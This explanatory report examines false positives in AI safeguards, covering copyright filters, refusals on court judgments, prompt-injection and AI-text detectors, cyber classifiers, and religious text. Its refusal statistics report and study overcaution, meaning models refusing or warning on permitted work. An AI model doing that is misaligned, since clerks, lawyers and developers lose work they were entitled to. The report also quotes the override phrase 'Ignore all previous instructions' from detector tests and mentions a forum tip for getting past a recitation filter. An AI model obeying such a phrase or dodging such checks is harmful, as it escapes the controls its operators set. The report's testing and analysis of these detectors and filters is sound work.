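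It is also unclear whether a filter withheld all eight. The model wrote the refusal that gentic.news quotes, "I'm not able to reproduce the full license text verbatim", whereas the developers using Claude Code and Cursor got an error message in place of the output. The Reddit user also complained of "system reminders" set off by "overzealous regex triggers". These reminders seem to be notes that software adds to a conversation when a pattern matches, so a crude match may have prompted the model to refuse. The test therefore counts unfinished tasks, some of which may have nothing to do with the filter behind the earlier reports.

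Anthropic had not commented on the test when gentic.news reported it. The company's explanation of the error had the same wording in July 2024, before any of these reports, and still did not mention licences as of September 2026.

### Contracts and public records in Gemini

Google's Gemini models have a comparable filter, but the company's documentation gives conflicting descriptions of what it detects. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says a RECITATION stop means the output "may resemble certain data". Google Cloud's *vertexai.generative models.FinishReason* says it means the text "potentially contains copyright violations", and Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* says it means the response was flagged for "unauthorized citations". Comparing two texts can show that they are similar, but that is not enough to establish a violation.

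In *finishReason*, a developer named Daniel reported in June 2026 that the RECITATION filter kept interrupting a legal assistant built on Gemini 3 Flash. The assistant summarizes and analyses documents users upload, including contracts, leases, and police and court reports. In one case the prompt was 255,707 tokens long, and the filter stopped the answer after 347 tokens. In its message, Google said the material might resemble "existing copyrighted works" but named none. The response also lacked a field that Daniel's software expected, so the program crashed and the user saw only a generic error.

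Google didn't name a source, so we can't tell what the answer matched. It may have been a standard clause found in thousands of published contracts, or a statute the model quoted.

In an older case, Google did cite a source. Martin_Phee, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, had run some 24,000 documents from the website of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through Gemini 1.5 Flash, 3,000 of them the day before without any problem. Then the filter began stopping responses, although the prompt was the same, and Google cited a patent application that Martin_Phee was not using. The match could be innocent, because a company that patents a drug and also seeks approval for it has to describe the same compound to two authorities and has good reason to use the same words. The sudden start suggests that Google had changed the filter or its reference collection, although the new batch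 of documents may simply have contained more matches.

Google's filter has also stopped people from working with text they own. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas was translating a personal website, and every source that Google cited was a page of that site. The match was accurate, but it showed only that the user had published the text before. In *Encountering the finishReason*, another developer was extracting text from documents for which the developer's company held the rights. Stating this in the prompt did not help, and neither did describing the task as optical character recognition (reading text from images by machine). The developer asked whether Google could exempt particular domains or kinds of content.

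Google's staff told Halas that there was no way to bypass the filter. Their usual advice is to make the prompt more unusual and raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. That may help someone who wants a fresh product description, but a lawyer asking about the repair terms in a lease needs the exact wording, and a higher temperature avoids the match by making the quotation less accurate. Trying again may not work either, since *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* reports a RECITATION stop every time with the same prompt.

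These reports about Claude and Gemini show that the failure occurs, but not how often. People post on forums when something goes wrong and rarely post when a request succeeds. Only the companies know how many harmless requests went through.

### Text from the user and text from memory

When the user has supplied the text, a match is almost no evidence that the model memorized it. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks for the clause on repairs. A good answer quotes the clause, and if the clause is standard, the quotation will also match other leases in the reference collection. That match is about equally likely whether or not the model memorized those leases, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

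A filter can account for this with one extra step. After finding the passages in the answer that match the reference collection, it discards those that also appear in the prompt and applies its threshold to the rest. If the answer to the tenant contains 900 matching characters and 860 of them are in the uploaded lease, only 40 count. If a user pastes the first page of a novel and asks for the second, the second page still counts because it is not in the prompt.

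Anthropic's filter may already work this way, which would explain why mccoyb got the GPL after pasting it in, but one success is weak evidence. Gemini's behaviour with uploaded documents suggests that Google's filter makes no such allowance, or only a partial one.

The extra step would not settle every case. When the upload is a scanned image, the prompt contains no text to compare, and the user is asking the model to produce that text. A translation of an uploaded document may match a published translation that is not in the prompt. Someone can also upload a pirated novel and ask for a clean copy, so having a text does not prove permission to copy it. But that user already has the novel, so the filter prevents much less harm than when the model supplies the book from memory.

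### Criminal judgments

When a court document is blocked, the model itself is often the cause. A judgment in a rape case has to describe the rape, and a model trained to avoid such descriptions may decline to translate or summarize it. Researchers have measured these refusals in controlled tests, which they have not done for the licence blocks.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers, and its staff use them for draft translations and short summaries. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, built a test from the court's public criminal rulings. They started with more than 15,000 rulings, most of which contained nothing sensitive, and selected 648 long paragraphs that included at least one word from a list of obscene and violent terms. Three AI models ranked these paragraphs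 by severity, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe. They translated these into four languages and varied the task and instructions to produce 5,200 prompts, then ran each prompt three times.

| Model | Refused to summarize | Refused to translate | Added a warning to translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
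| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The extracts are the most disturbing that the researchers could find, so the rates are a poor guide to an average day at the court. The differences between models are more informative. Qwen3 processed every extract without a refusal or a warning, so the texts alone don't make refusal inevitable. Warnings matter too, because a clerk who asks for a translation should get the judgment without the model's commentary.

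Both models that refused often were more likely to refuse when the instruction was in the language of the judgment than when it was in the language of the desired output. The same request could also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) used less extreme material from the same court. It took 200 judgments, found by searching for types of offence, and divided their statements of fact into 1,652 paragraphs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, refused to extract the key information from 18.8% of the paragraphs in English. The share rose to 69.0% when the request began with a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. The same statement raised Apertus 8B's refusal rate in French from 1.1% to 19.3%. Small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused at most 0.5% of paragraphs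 in any language, with or without the statement.

An honest user's explanation of who they are can backfire, possibly because people trying to trick a model often claim authority too, and safety training may lead models to treat such claims as a warning sign. Kucherenko and colleagues did not establish the cause, and the effect is not universal. When Wuhrmann and colleagues gave the larger Llama 3.3 a one-sentence system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) that identified the court, refusals fell by half on a sample chosen to include many difficult requests. The two experiments differ in model, task and placement of the sentence, and any of these may explain the different results.

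### Prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a document to manipulate an AI system that reads it. Companies that process documents from outsiders often use a small classifier to check for such instructions before the main model reads the text. This classifier seems likely to flag contracts by mistake, since they consist largely of orders about what the parties shall and shall not do.

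Early detectors reacted to single words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests to find words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". They had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of these words, and checked them by hand. On this test set, called NotInject, Meta's Prompt Guard let through only three of the 339 sentences. A detector from the company deepset let through 5%, and version 2 of Protect AI's detector let through 57%. One detector flagged a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code.

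Li and Liu also showed how to reduce the problem. They trained a detector, tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately, and noted which ones it flagged as attacks, although a single token cannot be an attack. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch with those sentences added. The share of NotInject sentences it let through rose from 64% to 87%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before.

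Newer models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false positive rates between 0% and 4% for most of the guard models it tested, although Granite's rate rose from 1.8% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% on those with three. A low rate may only mean that a model doesn't check for injections. Llama Guard 3 let through 99.7% of the harmless sentences in Li and Liu's test but caught only 28% of the attacks.

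NotInject contains no contracts. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (November 2026) reported the first test on real ones. They ran eleven detectors on 683 commercial contracts from their own company's files and 510 from CUAD, a public collection of contracts filed with the US securities regulator. None of the contracts had been tampered with, so every flag was a false positive. They then planted manipulative instructions in 60 contracts from each collection and measured how often the altered contract scored higher than the original. In the last column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

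| Detector | Private contracts flagged | CUAD contracts flagged | Altered scored above original (CUAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.56 |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 0.59 |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 0.52 |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.51 |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0% | 0% | 0.49 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with instructions | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

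The small version of Prompt Guard 2 produces no false positives because it flags almost nothing, harmful or not. How often a filter flags trigger words is also a poor guide to how often it flags contracts. The original Prompt Guard flagged nearly all of NotInject but only 17% of the private contracts and 6% of those in CUAD.

Contracts are flagged partly because they are long. Most of the detectors read a contract in pieces of 512 tokens, and the test counted the whole contract as flagged if any piece scored above the threshold. The median contract had 13 pieces. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of pieces, independently of each other, it would flag 49% of 13-piece contracts (1 − 0.95¹³). The longest contract in CUAD had 152 pieces and would almost certainly be flagged. Real scores are not independent, because some contracts score high throughout, but a false positive rate measured on short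 prompts will still be far too low for long documents.

To find out whether legal language caused the blocking, Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 test sentences that differed in one feature at a time. Replacing "must" with "shall" changed the average score by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, in nine of the eleven detectors. Opening with "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" made little difference to most detectors, but raised the score of Protect AI's version 2 by 0.46, as much as "Ignore all previous instructions" did. Few of the detectors, therefore, mistake a contract's commands for an attacker's.

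Differences between contracts explained up to 97% of the variation in the detectors' scores, and planted instructions often made little difference. Scanning damage, such as stray spaces inside words, was common but explained only about 3%. The DistilBERT and deepset detectors have hardly learnt to recognize attacks. They flagged nearly every contract fragment by the time it reached 24 tokens, which is shorter than a typical contract sentence.

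Heimann and colleagues work for a contract-review company and propose the Claude-based check, so they have an interest in the comparison. But the CUAD contracts are public, so anyone can repeat that half of the test. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged 1.7% of the private contracts and 5% of those in CUAD. Having Opus review only the contracts that Haiku flagged removed the false positives on the private contracts, for less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus on every contract.

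### AI-text detectors

Detectors of machine-written text can wrongly flag legal writing for a related reason. Language models favour probable words, so some detectors treat low perplexity (highly predictable wording) as a sign of machine authorship, but a contract carefully drafted by a lawyer is also full of probable words.

The best-known false positive is the US Constitution, which several detectors attributed to AI in July 2023. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) explains that the text appears throughout every model's training data, nearly always with the same wording, so its perplexity is extremely low. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), from a company that sells a detector, describes the same failure with the Declaration of Independence.

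These examples are weaker evidence about ordinary legal writing than they seem. The Constitution is predictable to models because they have memorized it. A lease signed last week, which they have not memorized, may still score low because its clauses are conventional, but probably not as low. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, a 2025 review, cites a more relevant finding, that literature reviews in academic papers are particularly prone to false flags, presumably because their style is formal and formulaic.

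False positive rates depend heavily on the detection method. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on academic texts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced them much. False positive rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100% on the same texts, and detectors based on token statistics did worst. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two leading commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram, made very few mistakes on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT. But also counting low-confidence results and texts labelled "mixed" raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Admissions essays are also personal, and applicants try to make them distinctive, so a low rate on them is weak evidence of a low rate on conveyancing documents.

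*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that AI detectors flagged abstracts published from 2023 to 2025 at very different rates depending on the field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology abstracts, while GPTZero flagged 1.1% and 15.2%. Some of the theologians may have used AI, so these are not confirmed false positives. Finding out would require running the detectors on abstracts from each field written before ChatGPT.

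## Why is ordinary code flagged as copied or dangerous?

Similarity-based filters can flag standard code as copied, and content-based filters can flag defensive security work as an attack. The evidence on copying is older and much better, because GitHub manually classified every alarm a filter raised in an internal trial of Copilot.

### Copilot's recitations in 2021

Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work during its early development. To find out how often Copilot quoted its training data, a machine learning engineer at GitHub collected the 453,780 Python suggestions they had received by 7 May 2021. These came from 396 user weeks, meaning calendar weeks in which one person used Copilot to write Python.

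The filter split code into "words", counting each bracket or punctuation mark as a word and ignoring spaces and line breaks. It flagged a suggestion if at least 60 words appeared in the same order in the training data, or roughly six lines at an average of about ten words per line. Code the user had already typed counted towards the 60, so even a short completion could be flagged if it finished a common snippet.

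The filter flagged 473 suggestions, or about one in 960. Of these, 288 were near-repeats of another flagged suggestion. A developer might type a comment after receiving a suggestion, and Copilot would then offer nearly the same code again. Removing the repeats left 185 suggestions, and the engineer judged 144 of them harmless.

Some of the harmless matches between Copilot's output and its training data were long repetitive sequences, such as the same web page tag over and over. Others were standard lists, including the prime numbers, the Greek alphabet and stock market tickers. The rest were common, straightforward solutions to tasks that leave the programmer few choices. In one example, Copilot used BeautifulSoup, a tool for extracting data from web pages, to read a list from a Wikipedia article. The closest match in the training data used the same code to read a different article, then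 did something else with the result. An engineer compared such code to telling someone that you are taking out the trash, which many people have said before but which you aren't quoting from any of them.

The other 41 suggestions had something specific in common with existing code or comments, and the engineer called these recitations. They occurred once every ten user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks. Even so, all of them appeared in at least ten files of the training data, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. One was the GPL, which appeared over 700,000 times in training and which Copilot suggested as the start of an empty file. Another came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class, which is more troubling because a student who accepted it might hand in somebody else's answer.

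### Why 22% became 17%

Recitations made up 41 of the 185 distinct suggestions, or 22%. The engineer estimated that only about 17% of the alarms would be recitations if GitHub ran the filter on everything. This figure is probably lower because it includes the repeats. GitHub doesn't show the calculation, but its confidence interval of 14% to 21% matches about 80 cases out of 473. A sample of 185 would have given a wider interval.

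| | Distinct suggestions | All alarms, with repeats (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Recitations | 41 | 80 |
| Harmless | 144 | 393 |
| Total | 185 | 473 |
| Share that were recitations | 22% | 17% |

On this reading, a typical recitation triggered the filter about twice, and a typical harmless passage triggered it 2.7 times. A developer sees every alarm, including repeats, so 17% is the better guide to what using the filter would be like.

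The filter's precision was only 17%, but it flagged just 393 or so of more than 453,000 harmless suggestions, a false positive rate of about 0.09%. Precision was low because recitations were rare, making up about 0.02% of suggestions if the filter caught most of them. Nobody knows whether it did, since the engineer examined only the suggestions it flagged and warned that it would have trouble with some text from obvious sources.

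The sorting also required judgement. Other developers who helped said they were unsure in 34 cases, and GitHub published the data so that anyone who disagreed could sort it again. The users were all GitHub and Microsoft developers, who mostly work in files that already contain a lot of code. Students and people writing short scripts would probably see more recitations, because Copilot quoted most when it had little code to work from. GitHub later made Copilot wait for a minimum amount of code before offering suggestions, so some of the 473 would no longer appear.

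### Blocking or citing

The engineer concluded that Copilot should tell users when it is quoting and from where. In 2023, GitHub began testing this feature, called code referencing, which must search billions of files within 10 to 20 milliseconds.

GitHub's 1% ceiling for matches with the current filter is not directly comparable to the 0.1% figure from 2021. The current filter checks passages of 150 characters, which are probably shorter than the 60-word passages counted in 2021, and its index covers all public repositories, whether or not Copilot trained on them. Gabel and Su's measurements suggest that many 150-character matches will be accidental.

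Customers can set Copilot to discard matching suggestions or show them with references. Copilot records references for a suggestion that appears as the user types only after the user accepts it, and it doesn't check code that the user wrote or altered. Copilot's cloud agent, which carries out whole programming tasks, records matches in its session log.

Based on the 2021 figures, blocking flagged suggestions would have withheld about 393 harmless ones to stop 80 recitations, most of them copies of code that was already widely circulated. Citing the source instead would have shown each user a little over one note a week. Some developers want these notes because they can lead to a maintained library that does the same job, or to a project they would like to join.

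A citation is less useful when the same code appears in many repositories. According to GitHub, these repositories often have different and even conflicting licences, and a list of a hundred of them doesn't show who wrote the code first. GitHub also mentions a study of Python code in which many matches were too generic to trace to an original. A missing citation is weak evidence that code is original, since the index leaves out private repositories and code outside GitHub.

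Chatbots that offer links are worse than an index at tracing code to its source. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) gave Bing Copilot and Gemini programming queries in six languages and compared the code they wrote with the pages they linked to. The links were noisy and had limited value for tracing the code's origin. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that checks links before showing them. It searches the web for likely sources, measures how similar each one is to the generated code, and then looks for a licence. This removes irrelevant links, but the model did not necessarily learn from a page that contains similar code.

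### Striking similarity

LiCoEval, a test of how well language models comply with software licences, requires a closer match than most filters do. It looks for "striking similarity", a likeness so close that it rules out independent creation. *CodeGenLink* describes LiCoEval as analysing similarity to check whether generated code was in a model's training set.

The standard for calling code copied requires that independently written code would almost never produce the same match, so P(match | independent) in Bayes' rule must be close to zero. A minimum match length can't guarantee this. A strict standard has higher precision but lower recall, because it misses copies that the model has shortened or reworded. It also doesn't establish whether the copying was wrongful, for example when Copilot reproduces the text of the GPL.

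Figures based on a looser standard are harder to interpret. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT the signatures of Java methods (their names, inputs and output types) and the comments describing them, then compared the methods it wrote with existing copyleft code. The mean similarity score was above 0.70 out of 1 for 102 methods (1.48%), and the maximum similarity score was above 0.70 for 232 (3.35%). The researchers call such scores suspicious, but a signature and a comment already fix the names, the inputs and the task. Two programmers working from the same description would also write similar code, and without a human baseline we can't tell how much of the similarity comes from memorization.

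They also showed ChatGPT the rest of the class, the larger unit of code that contained the method. In most cases the similarity stayed the same, but in several it rose. This seems to contradict GitHub's finding that Copilot quotes when it lacks context, probably because the two kinds of context were different. GitHub's employees were writing new programs, so their files made Copilot less likely to reproduce code it had seen. A class from a published project makes the model more likely to produce that project's version of the missing method, either because the model remembers it or because the surrounding names make it easy to guess.

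### Why defence looks like attack

Defenders have to do much of what attackers do. An administrator who wants to list the machines on a company's network writes a loop that tries each address and notes which ones answer, and an intruder may write the same loop. After fixing a flaw, a careful programmer adds a test that sends the program the malicious input and confirms that it is now rejected, so the test contains part of the attack. Programmers also use hostile-sounding terms for routine work, such as killing processes, injecting dependencies and sending payloads.

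In mid-2026, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in), developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
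| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

The text of a request doesn't always show which row it belongs in. An analyst studying malware and a criminal repairing it may paste in the same file and ask what a function does. Finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other widely available models could also find it, and high-risk otherwise. To apply that rule exactly, a classifier would need information about what competing models can do, which changes as they improve. For penetration testing, Anthropic says the difference is who does the work and with what authorization. The code shows neither, which is one reason the company runs a verified-access scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

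Anthropic handles this uncertainty with what it calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers also block some work that the company would rather allow. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which in effect lowered the threshold for blocking a request.

Anthropic also defines false positives more narrowly than is usual. Its system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety, defines them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block penetration testing in Fable, even when the network's owner has hired the tester and the work does no harm, so it doesn't count these blocks as false positives. Security professionals who count their own interrupted tasks will therefore get a higher number than Anthropic, even if both count correctly.

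### Complaints from users

The most puzzling complaint involves edits with no security content. *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a bug report posted on Cursor's forum in April, describes an error citing Anthropic's usage policy after requests to change a setting from true to false, make a test fail instead of pass, or write "Hello, world!". The user reported that the error became more frequent, even when they repeated the same prompt.

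A coding tool usually sends the model more than the latest instruction, including open files and earlier messages. Something else in the project may have triggered the classifier, and a longer conversation contains more text that could do so. The user included a request number but not the files, so only Anthropic could check what was sent. If the project was harmless, the block was still a false positive, but the one-line request may have contributed little to it.

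People who work in security have also complained. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed routine incident response, intrusion detection and basic forensics tasks to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis as benign, so at least some of these would be false positives even by its own definition. However, Lee was describing initial testing, and the account doesn't include how many tasks went through.

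Researchers quoted in the French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* complained that simple code analysis set off Fable 5's filters, and blamed keywords. Anthropic describes its safeguards as trained classifiers, not word lists. A classifier can look like a word list from the outside because it may learn to rely heavily on a few words.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* acknowledges that even users with verified access may have legitimate work blocked.

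### What the companies have measured

The figures that companies have released mostly don't measure false positives. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers every topic and includes correct alarms. It is also compatible with Lee's experience, because if security work made up 3% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt all of them and the average could still stay under 5%.

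Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 after the US government imposed export controls over a jailbreak. The model returned in July with a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure is the classifier's recall on one method of attack and doesn't measure how often it blocks harmless requests.

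OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same month. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. That figure includes everything the safeguards blocked, whether or not it was harmful. If the old safeguards caught 30% of harmful activity, perfect ones would catch only 3.3 times as much from the same users. The rest of a tenfold increase would have to come from harmless requests, a broader definition of harm or more attackers. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience benign users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

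News outlets reported Anthropic's main claim about Fable 5.1, released in September, in two ways. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. These measures differ because interventions also include harmful requests that were correctly stopped. Suppose the old classifier stopped 100 requests, 70 of them harmless, and the new one catches just as many harmful ones. A 60% reduction in false positives would then cut the harmless requests stopped from 70 to 28, but total interventions would fall by only 42%, from 100 to 58.

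| | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests stopped | All interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 60% fewer false positives | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| 60% fewer interventions | 10 | 30 | 40 |

A percentage reduction without a starting rate doesn't show how many honest users still run into the filter. A drop in the false positive rate from 10% to 4% and a drop from 1% to 0.4% are both 60% reductions. The system card does support the direction of the claim. In it, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

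Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them shows how the safeguards affect performance. Mythos is available only to approved users (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes the gap to cyber safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to security.

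The classifiers probably interrupted more than 5.1% of the tasks, because the fallback model would have solved some of the interrupted ones anyway. For example, if Mythos could solve 80% of the interrupted tasks and the fallback model 60% (both hypothetical figures), the classifiers would have had to interrupt about a quarter of the test to lower the score by 5.1 points. If some of the tasks did involve security, part of the loss was intended. The comparison is still stronger evidence than a forum complaint, because both versions attempted the same tasks.

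Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. These figures include correct blocks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, and if people made the same kinds of request, the reduction must have come almost entirely from requests that posed little danger, and false positives in cybersecurity fell by more than 60%.

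The second condition may not hold, because Anthropic widened its verified-access scheme in October and some security professionals may have moved to Mythos, where they now make the requests that Fable used to block. Multiplying the two 60% reductions to get an 84% drop in interruptions to security work from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 has no clear meaning, because the September figure may refer to false positives or to interventions per session for some users, while the November figure refers to blocks.

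OpenAI's later figures mainly measure how well its models catch attacks. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra says it also refuses fewer harmless requests than Sol. This is the right comparison, but the statement covers challenging requests in general and does not give a false positive rate for security code.

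The trend may have reversed since then. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the two models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after noticing that the models were less resistant to jailbreaks. Both models also reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not. If the new boundaries are stricter, the models probably refuse more harmless requests too.

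## Why are scripture, liturgy and traditional music blocked or claimed?

A Gemini user who wanted a Hebrew passage translated got a RECITATION stop because of its resemblance to existing text. According to the forum thread *Is there a workaround for the 'Recitation' response?*, Google cited a page of Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, that shows four verses of 2 Samuel with midrash, the traditional rabbinic commentary. The verses describe a plague that kills 70,000 people, but Google rated the probability of harm as negligible in all four of its categories.

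### Old texts and new translations

The Hebrew text of Samuel is more than two thousand years old, and nobody owns it. A translation is a new work, and its copyright usually lasts for decades after the translator's death. Sefaria hosts both kinds of text. According to its help page, quoted by the user in the thread, most texts are labelled with a Creative Commons licence (a standard permission to reuse a work), a public-domain notice or a copyright notice. Google's citation gave the page's address but didn't identify the translation or its licence, so it doesn't show whether anyone owned the matching text.

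A new translation of scripture is likely to resemble older ones, because translators work from the same source, try to stay close to it, and reuse familiar phrases from earlier versions. But the match in this case was about 1,850 characters long, which is too long for coincidence if the filter requires exact wording. Gemini had probably memorized a published translation and was reproducing it. The user said the cited page covered only part of the passage, so the filter also withheld text for which Google had named no source.

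The block depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped, while Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 3,000 tokens of the same material. One respondent suggested asking for each line as a separate item in a data structure, to break up the pattern that triggers the filter. If that works, the filter protects nobody, because the user still gets the same words with different punctuation.

Users can mistake a copyright block for censorship. Beliefnet (2026) describes complaints that ChatGPT's voice mode declined to read from the Bible, saying "My guidelines won't let me talk about that." Some users concluded that OpenAI was suppressing scripture, and a Reddit post had made a similar claim in 2023 about a verse in Leviticus on homosexuality. *The Christian Post* then tested the chatbot and found that it would not recite Genesis 2, or any other passage, unless the user asked for the King James Version.

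The King James Version dates from 1611 and is free to use in most countries, although the Crown still controls its printing in the United Kingdom. Many modern translations are under copyright. They contain the same stories and commandments, so a filter triggered by subject matter should have blocked the King James Version too. The cause was therefore probably copyright, and OpenAI could have avoided the complaints by making a public-domain translation the default.

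### Tests on public-domain text

In *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how well language models distinguish copyrighted works from public-domain ones. They collected 100 popular poems and 100 best-selling books that are out of copyright in most countries, along with 50 copyrighted books and the lyrics of the 100 most-streamed songs on Spotify. They prompted each model twice per work, once asking for the text by title and once pasting in its first 50 words with no instruction. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I apologize".

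Youden's J here is the share of copyrighted works refused minus the share of free ones refused.

| Model | Free books refused | Copyrighted books refused | J | Free poems refused | Copyrighted lyrics refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 0.00 | 81% | 87% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 0% | −0.17 | 14.5% | 2.5% | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 49% | 0.47 | 1.5% | 58.5% | 0.57 |

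Claude 3 Haiku refused free and copyrighted books equally often, so its refusals didn't indicate whether a book was copyrighted. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than chance because it refused free books more often than copyrighted ones. GPT-4o did much better, and the table understates its performance. It refused 98% of the time when asked for copyrighted books by title. It never refused when given only their opening words, but a pasted paragraph isn't clearly a request for anything.

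All three models are now obsolete, and *SHIELD* contains no scripture. The difficulty remains, however, because copyright depends on dates, places and contracts that don't appear in the text. Liu and colleagues therefore added a system that identifies the work, searches the web for its copyright status, and tells the model to refuse only if the work is protected. With it, the commercial models refused 92–100% of the copyrighted books and lyrics, and a case study found no increase in refusals of works free of copyright. Liu and colleagues did not settle whether a model should comply for 20 other books that are under copyright in some countries but not others.

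Later models also produced refusals of this kind. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia, which anyone may copy with attribution. GPT models occasionally declined, citing length and "copyright policies". The prompt already contained the passage, so a refusal could not have kept it from the user.

### Prayers rated as violent or toxic

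Content-based filters also misclassify religious language. In *Violence high when prompt contains "Allahu akbar"*, a user of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service reported that the phrase made the filter rate any prompt as high-severity violence. One blocked prompt praised someone for listening calmly to a recitation of the Quran, and it passed once the user removed its last two words.

"Allahu akbar" means "God is greatest", and Muslims say it many times in their daily prayers. A classifier trained on the phrase mostly in reports of terrorist attacks could learn to treat it as a sign of violence. A user whose prayer was blocked tried the filter's most permissive setting, which blocks only content rated as high severity, but the prayer was still blocked because it had the top rating. The classifier needs training examples of the phrase in ordinary devotional use, because an operator can't correct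 such a mistake by raising the threshold.

Old-fashioned language can have the same effect. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran a publicly available toxicity classifier on historical books and newspapers they wanted to use as training data. A passage on food laws and tithes from the King James Version scored 0.99 out of 1, the same as a newspaper report of a man who cut his mother's throat. An inscription from an eighteenth-century French church bell, full of capitals and scanning errors, scored 0.97.

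Arnett and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacted to the Bible passage's archaic style because it had learnt from modern web text. The passage hardly seems to deserve the same score as a killing, although a modern reader might object to its rule that Israelites may sell foreigners meat they are forbidden to eat themselves. The examples are among the highest-scoring texts the researchers found, so they show how the classifier fails but not how often.

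Naming a religion can also raise a text's score. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited commercial moderation services and identified the words that contributed most to their false positives. For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 were words for groups of people. "Jews" and "Islam" were among the words that led services to flag harmless sentences. The test sentences came from two collections built for hate speech research, so the audit did not measure error rates for prayers or sermons, which often use such words.

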